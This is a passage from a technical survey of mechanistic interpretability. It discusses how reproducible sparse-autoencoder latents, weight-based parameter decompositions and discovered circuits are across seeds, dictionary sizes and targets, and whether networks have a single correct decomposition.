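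The agreement also depends on how the SAEs are trained. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. SAEs with the L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, probably because they used the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

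### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether a larger dictionary would bring analysts closer to a definitive list of parts. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part is made up of smaller ones). The seed results count against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they introduced stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. In that case, the latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

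Trying every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the latents by cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they called a latent novel if its best match in the smaller SAE had a cosine below 0.7. Adding these latents usually reduced the error, while adding the others usually increased it. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest in groups, they went from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. On average the reconstruction improved at each stage, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. However, the threshold for novelty is the analysts' choice, and they used 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, another language model.

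Some differences between dictionaries of different sizes are refinements, in which one latent splits into several more specific ones. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, which split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits, and one to encoded text. But some latents in larger SAEs resembled several latents in smaller ones, which simple splitting would not explain.

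Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although the network has only six basic features. Two observers could still translate between these dictionaries, because "blue" covers the three combinations that contain blue, just as each tool in the expression program consisted of three of its nine methods. They could not translate a novel latent, which has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

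To find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Many of the meta-SAE's directions resembled latents in smaller SAEs. So the latents in a large dictionary are often not atomic, at least in the sense that one can write their directions as short sums of other interpretable directions. This does not show that the network assembles "Einstein" from these pieces when it runs. Another analyst might also get different pieces by using a different dictionary size, sparsity rule or seed for the meta-SAE.

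Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical parts exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, so two analysts with different tasks may reasonably choose different dictionaries.

### Unstable latents in reproducible subspaces

When a latent fails to reappear under a new seed, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations altogether, or it may have described the same part with different directions. Three perpendicular directions in ordinary space show how the second can happen:

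- first seed: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)
- second seed: (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3

The directions in the second set are also perpendicular to each other and have length 1. The highest cosine between any direction in one set and any in the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two runs have no matching directions. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so one can describe any point in it using either set.

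Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that something similar happens in real SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs.

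This is much better agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the numbers aren't directly comparable. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match.

The unstable latents also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of latents, using four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because unstable latents are active less often. Losing the stable latents still did far more damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to the language model's predictions when it used that reconstruction. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

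The researchers then compared the spaces that the latents span. The unstable latents in different SAEs had different individual directions, but these lay largely in the same subspace. A classifier trained to tell unstable directions from the rest in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, the subspace is large. Its effective number of dimensions was about 60% of that of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Readers therefore learn little about what an unstable latent does if an auditor reports only that it lies there.

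To check whether shared subspaces could cause this kind of instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features point in random directions, and the other 20 all lie in a single plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. They trained TopK SAEs on this data with several seeds and checked which features the SAEs recovered.

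Latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although the SAEs recovered information about the plane those features lie in. The researchers had built all 20 features into the data, so a latent can be unstable even when there is a correct answer that the SAE fails to recover. They partly recovered the features by grouping data points that activated exactly one unstable latent.

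The artificial plane has only 2 of 32 dimensions, far more restricted than the subspace in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their model shows one way instability can arise, and doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

They also used the repeated runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared across seeds. They then filled a new SAE of the original size with the latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, while a dictionary built from the latents that reappeared least often did much worse. The extra training made some selected latents less reproducible, perhaps because less stable directions help with reconstruction. Building such a dictionary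 requires several training runs, and the result does not show that a single run could be equally stable without any drawback.

Changing the sparsity rule can also make latents more stable, but it often makes the reconstruction worse. The table compares SAEs of the same size on the same layer of GPT-2, with about 60 active latents per token.

| Sparsity rule | Variation in activations explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
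|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| TopK | 89% | 10% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one SAE trained for several values of k) | 88% | 3% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 3% | 62% |

More training did not remove the problem. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most latents became unstable, but many still received automatic descriptions that scored well. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned, and auditors should check the latent's stability before they trust it.

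### Dividing the weights instead

An SAE describes the activations but not the computation that produces them. Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights, which do the computing. It assumes that a network doesn't need all of its knowledge for every input. If one part of the weights stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that part shouldn't change the network's answer to a question about French verbs.

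*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and writes this list as a sum of parameter components, each a list of the same length. One component can therefore involve many units in several layers. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, as few as possible are needed for any one input, and each is simple.

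For each input, APD estimates how strongly each component affects the network's output from how the output would respond to small changes in the weights. It then adds up the k components with the largest effects and runs the network with the sum as its weights. Training reduces the difference between the resulting output and the original network's. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small artificial networks whose correct parts they knew, including the one that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. APD recovered the known parts with small errors, but it was impractical for a real language model because every component was as large as the network.

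Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which followed later in 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents,

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … ,

in which every U and V is a single list of numbers. A matrix of the form UVᵀ has rank one, meaning that it reads only one direction and writes only one. If the activations are x, the subcomponent measures how far x points along V and outputs U multiplied by the result. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can represent features in superposition.

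SPD also replaces the fixed number k, as Christensen and Smith (2025) describe in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. A separate small network learns to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can take any value from fully off to fully on, so the output must not depend on it. Training lowers g as far as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

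### Testing with an adversary

The latest version for whole models is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a language model with 67 million weights. It asks for four properties:

- The parts add up to the network's weights. A leftover piece for each matrix makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
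- As few parts as possible matter for any one input.
- The output stays the same whichever of the unimportant parts someone removes, in any combination and to any degree.
- Each part is simple. Every subcomponent has rank one, and a penalty discourages subcomponents that matter for many inputs.

Requiring the network to still work with any combination of the parts removed is much stricter than requiring it to work with all of them removed. Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing only one changes the output, even though removing both does not, so VPD has to count both as important.

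The stricter requirement also rules out a trivial solution. Someone could invent one component for each training text, choose it to give the right output for that text alone, and declare all the others unimportant for that text. With the others switched off, the output would be perfect, although the components would reveal nothing about how the network works. But if some of the others stay partly on, they interfere and change the output.

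No one can test every combination of thousands of subcomponents. SPD tries random combinations, which may miss the ones that cause large errors. VPD also searches for those. It starts from one setting of the unimportant subcomponents, repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the error, and then trains the decomposition to keep the error low at the final setting.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of their four-layer model. They allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents, but the method used only about 10,000, and about 205 of those mattered for a typical token. Many of the subcomponents had recognisable roles. For example, one responded to the word "it", and another to words such as "and", "or" and "but".

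These parts do not match the ones that the model's designers built in. Each attention layer, which moves information between tokens, has six heads, and researchers often treat a head as a module. Most of the subcomponents that determine which tokens the heads attend to have weights in all six. Two of these subcomponents interact to make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the interaction eliminated that attention in those heads. An observer who studied one head at a time would have seen only part of this interaction.

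The decomposition only partly meets its own requirements. With random settings for the unimportant subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27% of its training. A 20-step search for harmful settings changes the predictions noticeably, with a divergence of 0.83 (zero means no change). After 320 steps the divergence is 40, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want better robustness but don't think it should be perfect, because an adversary can exploit random interference from parts that normally play no role. They aren't sure how much robustness is enough. They also saw signs that some subcomponents had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the activations pointed along V or against it, so rank-one parts can be polysemantic too.

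The size of the dictionary seems to matter less than it does for SAEs. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the allowed number of subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main run, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder latents in use rose almost in proportion to the number allowed.

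The runs may have found different subcomponents even though the number stayed constant. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders of two sizes. We would expect this if VPD doesn't split its parts. But the researchers also found low similarity between VPD runs in general, so part of the difference may come from subcomponents that had no match at all.

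### How well the weight-based parts agree across seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues report agreement between seeds for VPD and for transcoders in an appendix. They measure this with mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the cosine similarity between each part and its best match in the other run, averaged over parts. For VPD, they also give the score against an untrained decomposition, which shows roughly how much agreement to expect by chance.

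| What they compared | Score between seeds | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write (U) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read (V) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents (U and V together) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, subcomponents clustered into larger components | 0.32 | none given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | none given |
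| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 | none given |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | none given |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 | none given |

VPD runs agree with each other far more than chance would explain, but a score of about 0.5 is well short of a match. The score of 0.28 for whole subcomponents understates the agreement, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their U and V directions. Two subcomponents with a cosine of 0.53 for both directions would score 0.28.

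Whether VPD or transcoders look more consistent depends on how the transcoders were trained. VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, and it scores slightly better than transcoders trained to do the same. Analysts normally train transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, and those score much better than VPD. This is probably because they have less freedom, since they must reproduce everything in the layer's output, including activity that doesn't affect the model's predictions. Two auditors who used these transcoders would agree more often, but some of what they agreed on might be irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

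Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores, because they doubt a network has a single correct set of mechanisms. Networks may be easy to train because many different solutions work about equally well, and there may likewise be many decompositions that describe one network faithfully. They would like runs with different seeds to agree, but they care more about whether the parts are faithful to the network's computation.

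Some disagreement between seeds is harmless. A part of the computation may need a matrix of rank two or more, which can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in many ways. For example, one run can split a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged into a piece for each number, while another run splits it into a piece for their sum and a piece for their difference. The pieces differ but add up to the same matrix. If this were the main cause of disagreement, clustering the pieces into larger components should bring the runs much closer together. Clustering raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. However, Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned the clustering carefully, so it may have grouped the wrong pieces.

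### Observers with different targets

Auditors often want to explain one behaviour rather than a whole model. Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, including a few whose removal made the model much less likely to name the right sport.

A few sentences leave most of the decomposition undetermined because they activate only some of the input directions the weights act on. Subcomponents have to behave correctly along those directions but are unconstrained along the rest, so removing one may have unpredictable effects on other texts.

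In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) address this by training on two streams of text. The target stream contains what the analyst wants to explain, and the other contains ordinary text. Each weight matrix also has a catch-all component that holds whatever its subcomponents leave out. The catch-all stays on for ordinary text, but an adversary can switch it off for target text, so the subcomponents must be able to produce the output without it. A penalty on active subcomponents in both streams moves anything the target doesn't need into the catch-all.

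They tested the method on the same 67-million-weight model, targeting two unfinished lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The model completes them with the usual abbreviations, "np" and "pd".

Vigouroux and Sharkey first repeated the decomposition with another seed. They paired the subcomponents of the two runs by the similarity of their whole matrices, then compared their U and V directions. Agreement was strong overall, well above an untrained baseline. The directions that subcomponents read were especially similar, but the directions they wrote were less consistent in the matrices that determine where attention heads attend. There, two matrices can both drift from the original in ways that still let them work together. The runs agreed better than those for the full model, but two short prompts are also a much easier task.

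The other check compared observers whose targets overlap. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model for the numpy line alone, for the pandas line alone, and for both together. The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them closely matched one from at least one of the single-line decompositions:

| Where the joint subcomponents had a match | Number |
|---|---|
| Numpy decomposition only | 18 |
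| Pandas decomposition only | 19 |
| Both | 32 |
| Neither | 8 |

So an observer who studied only the numpy line would have found many of the parts that an observer of both lines found, but missed those that only the pandas line needs. They differ mostly in coverage, which doesn't make either wrong. Either the change of target or chance could explain the eight unmatched subcomponents. To tell which, one would count how many of the 77 have a match when only the seed changes.

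The agreement is much less clear when one target is far broader than the other. On the same two lines, the decomposition of the full model uses 1,708 subcomponents instead of 77. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that a narrow target can merge parts. If two subcomponents in one matrix are always active together in the same proportion on the target, one subcomponent can replace both. Only texts that activate one without the other would reveal that they are separate. If merging were the only cause of the difference, the full decomposition would refine the targeted one, and an analyst could translate between them by adding up subcomponents.

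But a narrow target can also capture only some of a part. In one artificial network, a matrix copies two numbers that together encode five features. The method found only the piece of the matrix that handles one feature when that feature was the target, but it recovered the whole matrix when the target included three features. Here the narrow observer's part is a fragment of the broad observer's part, whereas merging makes it a combination of several of the broad observer's parts.

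A broader target involves more of the model. For CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 subcomponents with about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition needed. With only these subcomponents, the model could still predict CSS fairly well, but not English or Python. Many of them were also active on other kinds of text, so removing all 1,638 would have damaged the model's predictions on those texts too. A few were very specific, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

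Targeted parts can be precise enough to edit. In a larger, 12-layer model, the researchers took two pairs of subcomponents specific to the numpy and pandas lines and swapped the directions they write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions for most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that the subcomponents do what the researchers thought, since training did not include the swap. However, the test covers short memorised phrases, and a behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests is probably harder to isolate.

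A targeted decomposition may also miss a backup mechanism. If a network has two mechanisms for the same job, the method can reproduce the output with only one and leave the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small network that learned to copy a number in two separate ways, and their method missed many of the duplicate parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition.

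In the invented example, the auditor's target would be a collection of dangerous requests. A second auditor who collected different requests, or added harmless ones that the model also refuses, might report finer, coarser or additional parts, even with the same method and seed. Each report should therefore specify the target text as exactly as the method. The auditors could then repeat the nested test by decomposing the model for each collection alone and both together, with at least two seeds for each target. If the parts differ no more between collections than between seeds, there is no sign that the choice of requests affected the result.

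## Whether one behaviour has one correct explanation

Two auditors who divide up a whole model make many choices, so they may well end up with different parts. If both ask only how the model produces one behaviour, a single answer seems more likely. Researchers often write as if there were one, referring to "the circuit" for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, collected examples of this wording and tested the assumption of a single explanation on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

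### Starting from the place or from the algorithm

An explanation of this kind has two parts: the steps that lead from input to output (the algorithm) and the units that carry out each step (the location). Researchers can start with either.

In the strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", the researcher first looks for a circuit that produces the behaviour without the rest of the network, a search called circuit discovery, and then works out what each part of the circuit does. Researchers commonly judge a circuit by its error, the share of inputs on which it gives a different answer from the full network.

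In the "what-then-where" approach, the researcher first guesses the network's algorithm, then looks for units whose activations correspond to the algorithm's intermediate steps. If changing those activations has the same effect on the output as changing the steps, the algorithm is causally aligned with the network.

A small invented network shows how both work. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden units:

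p = max(0, A + B)

q = max(0, A + B − 1)

The output is p − 2q, which counts as 1 if it is above 0.5 and as 0 if not.

| A | B | p | q | p − 2q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An obvious guess at the algorithm is "at least one input is on, but not both". Then p would represent "at least one" and q would represent "both".

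An interchange intervention tests the guess by mixing two runs. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). When the network runs on the source, q is 1. We then run it on the base with q set to 1, and the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0. The same intervention on the algorithm takes "both" from the source and "at least one" from the base. The two conditions are true, so the algorithm also answers 0.

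Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of all such pairs on which network and algorithm agree. With n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [network's answer = algorithm's answer],

where b is the base, s is the source, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Four inputs make 16 pairs. Both p and q match on all 16, so each has an IIA of 1. A wrong guess does worse. If someone claimed that p carries "both", only 6 of the 16 pairs would match, for an IIA of 0.375.

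The network still computes XOR if we add a third hidden unit, r, that computes the same thing as p, and change the output to p + r − 4q. The circuit with only p and q also computes XOR, as does the one with only r and q. All three have zero error, so that criterion doesn't favour any of them. The interchange test is stricter here. Swapping p alone matches on 14 of 16 pairs, because r still carries the old value, while swapping p and r together matches on all 16. In trained networks, though, even the stricter test doesn't identify a single correct explanation.

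### Every explanation of a nine-unit network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR. With nine units and 18 connections, the network was small enough for them to test every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then looked for ways to read the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR. A reading had to be consistent, meaning that each unit's gate, applied to the values assigned to the units feeding it, always gives that unit's assigned value. The circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 each.

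The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for sets of units that could carry the intermediate steps. They counted only mappings with an IIA of 1 and left out any that a larger perfect mapping already covered. They found 159 such mappings in total, with at least one for each algorithm. Two algorithms is a small sample, since 56 different formulas for XOR fit into a network of this depth.

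The totals need careful interpretation because some of the explanations are very similar. For another network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all the perfect mappings they found. Two of the formulas place their steps on the same units and differ only in whether a unit's high activation means "at least one input is on" or its low activation means "neither is on". Most people would count these as one explanation written in two ways.

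Other differences are harder to dismiss. In one circuit of that second network, the first hidden unit can be read as "not both" if the analyst draws the line between low and high activations at −0.003, or as "neither" if the line is at 0.321. The unit next to it takes the other role in each case. Two analysts using these different lines would assign the roles the other way round, and both explanations pass the test. This resembles Simon's threshold problem, except that moving the threshold changes a unit's role instead of splitting a module.

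One possible reply is that the unit distinguishes three cases: no inputs on, one on and both on. A logic gate has only two output values, so any reading of the unit as a gate has to merge two of the cases. An analyst who described the unit as counting the inputs that are on would not have to choose which two to merge. Some of the conflict would then come from restricting explanations to gates, as Méloux and colleagues did. This reply does not account for the 85 circuits, which they found before reading any unit as a gate.

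The criteria also rule out many candidates. In the second network, only 4 of the 56 formulas had any perfect mappings, 12 in total. So an analyst whose explanation passes the interchange test has learned something about the network, even if several candidates pass.

### Larger networks, more tasks

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks with different random seeds and between two and five units in each hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing, and the circuit-first medians are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit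 with exactly one reading.

Training for more tasks had the opposite effect. With three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates learned at once rose to four, and changed little after that. The researchers had expected a fall, because a network of the same size that learns more tasks should have fewer spare units.

Language models are very large, but they also perform a great many tasks. Size and the number of tasks have opposite effects, and the toy experiments can't show which effect is stronger in a language model.

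Networks still had multiple explanations after better training. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the total number of interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

The researchers also tried a more realistic task, telling handwritten zeros from ones. The network had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and a single output. They could not enumerate the circuits of the whole network, so they examined the small final part separately, feeding it the activations that real images produce, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these can continue any valid circuit in the large first part, so the whole network has at least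 3,209 valid circuits if the first part has one, and none if it doesn't.

These are still toy networks. An explanation of a network that computes XOR has to fit only four possible inputs, while an explanation of a circuit in a language model has to fit a huge variety of texts, which could rule out many candidates. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might fade in larger models, but say that anyone who believes this should show why.

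### Circuits that change with the sample

Nobody can try every circuit in a language model. Instead, researchers score each connection and keep the important ones. They run the model on an ordinary prompt and on a corrupted version, which changes the detail that the answer depends on. Then they let a single connection carry the activation from the corrupted run while everything else stays the same. The score for connection e is the resulting change in the output:

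S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)).

Here x is the prompt, x′ is the corrupted version, M_e is what the connection carries, and Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The analyst averages the scores over many prompts and uses a rule, such as a cutoff, to decide which connections to keep.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) points out that this is an estimate from a sample, although researchers seldom report how much it varies. In GPT-2, the exact score of a typical connection varied across prompts by about half its average. Exact scores take too long to compute for large models, so most people use edge attribution patching (EAP), which predicts the effect from the slope of the output. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the average.

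To see how this affects the circuits, the researchers tested GPT-2 and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on three standard tasks: working out who receives something in a short story, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. For each task, they made 100 data sets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed (bootstrap resampling), and ran circuit discovery on each. They also tried new data sets and paraphrased prompts.

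| What changed between runs | Average overlap (Jaccard) | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling the same examples changed circuits more than using new ones did, likely in part because a resampled set contains repeats and so has fewer distinct examples. The rows also aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb task.

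The analyst's settings could matter even more. On the year task, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another gave one of 10. Their Jaccard overlap was 0.086, or three shared connections. On the task about who receives something, two circuits of six and nine connections had an overlap of 0.071, or one shared connection.

However, the circuits on that last task gave a different answer from the full model on at least about 70% of inputs. Because they failed to reproduce the behaviour, the differences between them don't show that it has two good explanations. The year task is better evidence, because both of its circuits had an error of about 20%.

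In their variance analysis, Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria. If several meet them, more data will not narrow them to one. Instability, however, may come from small samples or rough approximations and may shrink as these improve. Unstable results are to be expected when a problem is non-identifiable, but they don't prove that it is.

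Some of the variation comes from changing the question. When the researchers corrupted the prompts by adding noise, the circuits they found depended on how much noise they added. Different connections may respond to a slight disturbance than to a large one, so two analysts who used different amounts of noise would be asking different questions, and both results would be valid.

### Different circuits that do the same job

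Two circuits for one behaviour may look different but do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a meaningless sequence, for example by continuing "A B C D … A B C" with D.

The researchers kept this task fixed and varied only how common its tokens were in the models' training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, with three fresh samples for each, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. They found the circuits with ACDC, which corrupts one connection at a time and discards it if the model's output barely changes.

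The circuits looked specialised, and those from the same band always overlapped more on average than those from different bands, but the difference in Jaccard overlap was only 0.01 to 0.03. The overlap ranged from about 0.37 between bands in the largest model to 0.80 within bands in the smallest. Even when two runs of the largest model used the same band, their average overlap was only 0.39, so most of the disagreement between circuits did not come from changing the band.

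To test whether the differences affected what the circuits do, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one band. If the added connections were specialised for that band, they should help it much more than the others. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the rest. Across the five models, 81–97% of the benefit carried over to the other bands, a result the researchers call "phantom specialization".

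They also looked for a common core. Connections shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy, but those shared by at least three closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. So the circuits differ mainly in which extra connections they include, and a large part of each is replaceable. Removing any circuit still reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero.

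A test that never finds specialisation would give the same result, so the researchers built a case where they knew specialisation existed. They trained small networks either to copy from the prompt or to ignore it and use a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. In six networks, separate experiments confirmed that the two methods used different parts of the network.

| | Frequency bands, five Pythia models | Two known routes, six small networks |
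|---|---|---|
| Overlap between runs on the same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Share of the benefit that carries over | 81–97% | none |

This makes the main result more convincing, although a difference built into a small network is probably easier to detect than one that arises naturally in a language model. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same five models had similar results, with 94–99% of the benefit carrying over between bands.

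But the circuits aren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on common tokens reached only 72% accuracy on rarer ones, while circuits found on rarer tokens reached 92% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer tokens were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common tokens. The pattern did not appear in the agreement task.

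Another part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. When they replaced a model's internal state on a prompt from one band with its state on a prompt from another, every model but the smallest gave the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, usually one close to the end. The state may already contain the answer by then, in which case the swap would work whichever mechanism had produced that answer.

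How strictly researchers test a circuit also affects whether they see the differences. Many keep every outgoing connection from the circuit's components during the test, including connections that the method discarded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. An auditor using this lenient test could easily mistake an incomplete circuit for the full explanation.

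They present their result as evidence that the non-identifiability of toy networks persists in language models. This is true of where the computation happens, since many sets of connections meet the same criteria. But the XOR networks also allowed different algorithms, while the evidence here points to a single one, the familiar method of finding an earlier match and copying what followed. Two auditors of these models would probably agree on what the model does and disagree about many of the connections. The study covers one model family and two simple tasks, so it can't show whether the same holds for behaviours such as refusals.

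### Whether networks have joints

Results like these look like failures if one expects a network to have one correct division into parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work in terms of their internal parts, often seem to expect this. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has natural divisions to find. They argue that neurons, attention heads and layers are the wrong units, and that SAEs have not solved the problem. For instance, they consider it undesirable that an SAE's latents depend on its training data. SAEs trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have them.

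Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the idea of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which of these is the real level. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a single step, while an account of the cell explains that firing through a mechanism of ion channels. On this view, larger SAEs splitting latents into finer ones is a problem only if one expects a single right size. Williams and colleagues defend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

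The two positions are closer than they sound. Sharkey and colleagues want to divide networks into parts "for the purposes of interpretability", and define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. They also admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Williams and colleagues concede in a footnote that some interpretability researchers already seem to be pluralists.

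When two methods divide a system differently, someone who believes that systems have natural divisions will take the conflict as a sign that at least one method needs work. A pluralist will first ask whether the two decompositions serve different aims. The first approach can lead researchers to spend years looking for a division that doesn't exist, and the second can excuse a poor method.

The biological levels are also an easy case for pluralism, because each level refines the one above. Cross-cutting decompositions, such as the anatomy and development of Wimsatt's fruit fly, need a stronger argument. Williams and colleagues include cross-cutting models in their definition of pluralism, but the biological levels are no reason to expect such models to apply to a network.

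### The case for shared interfaces

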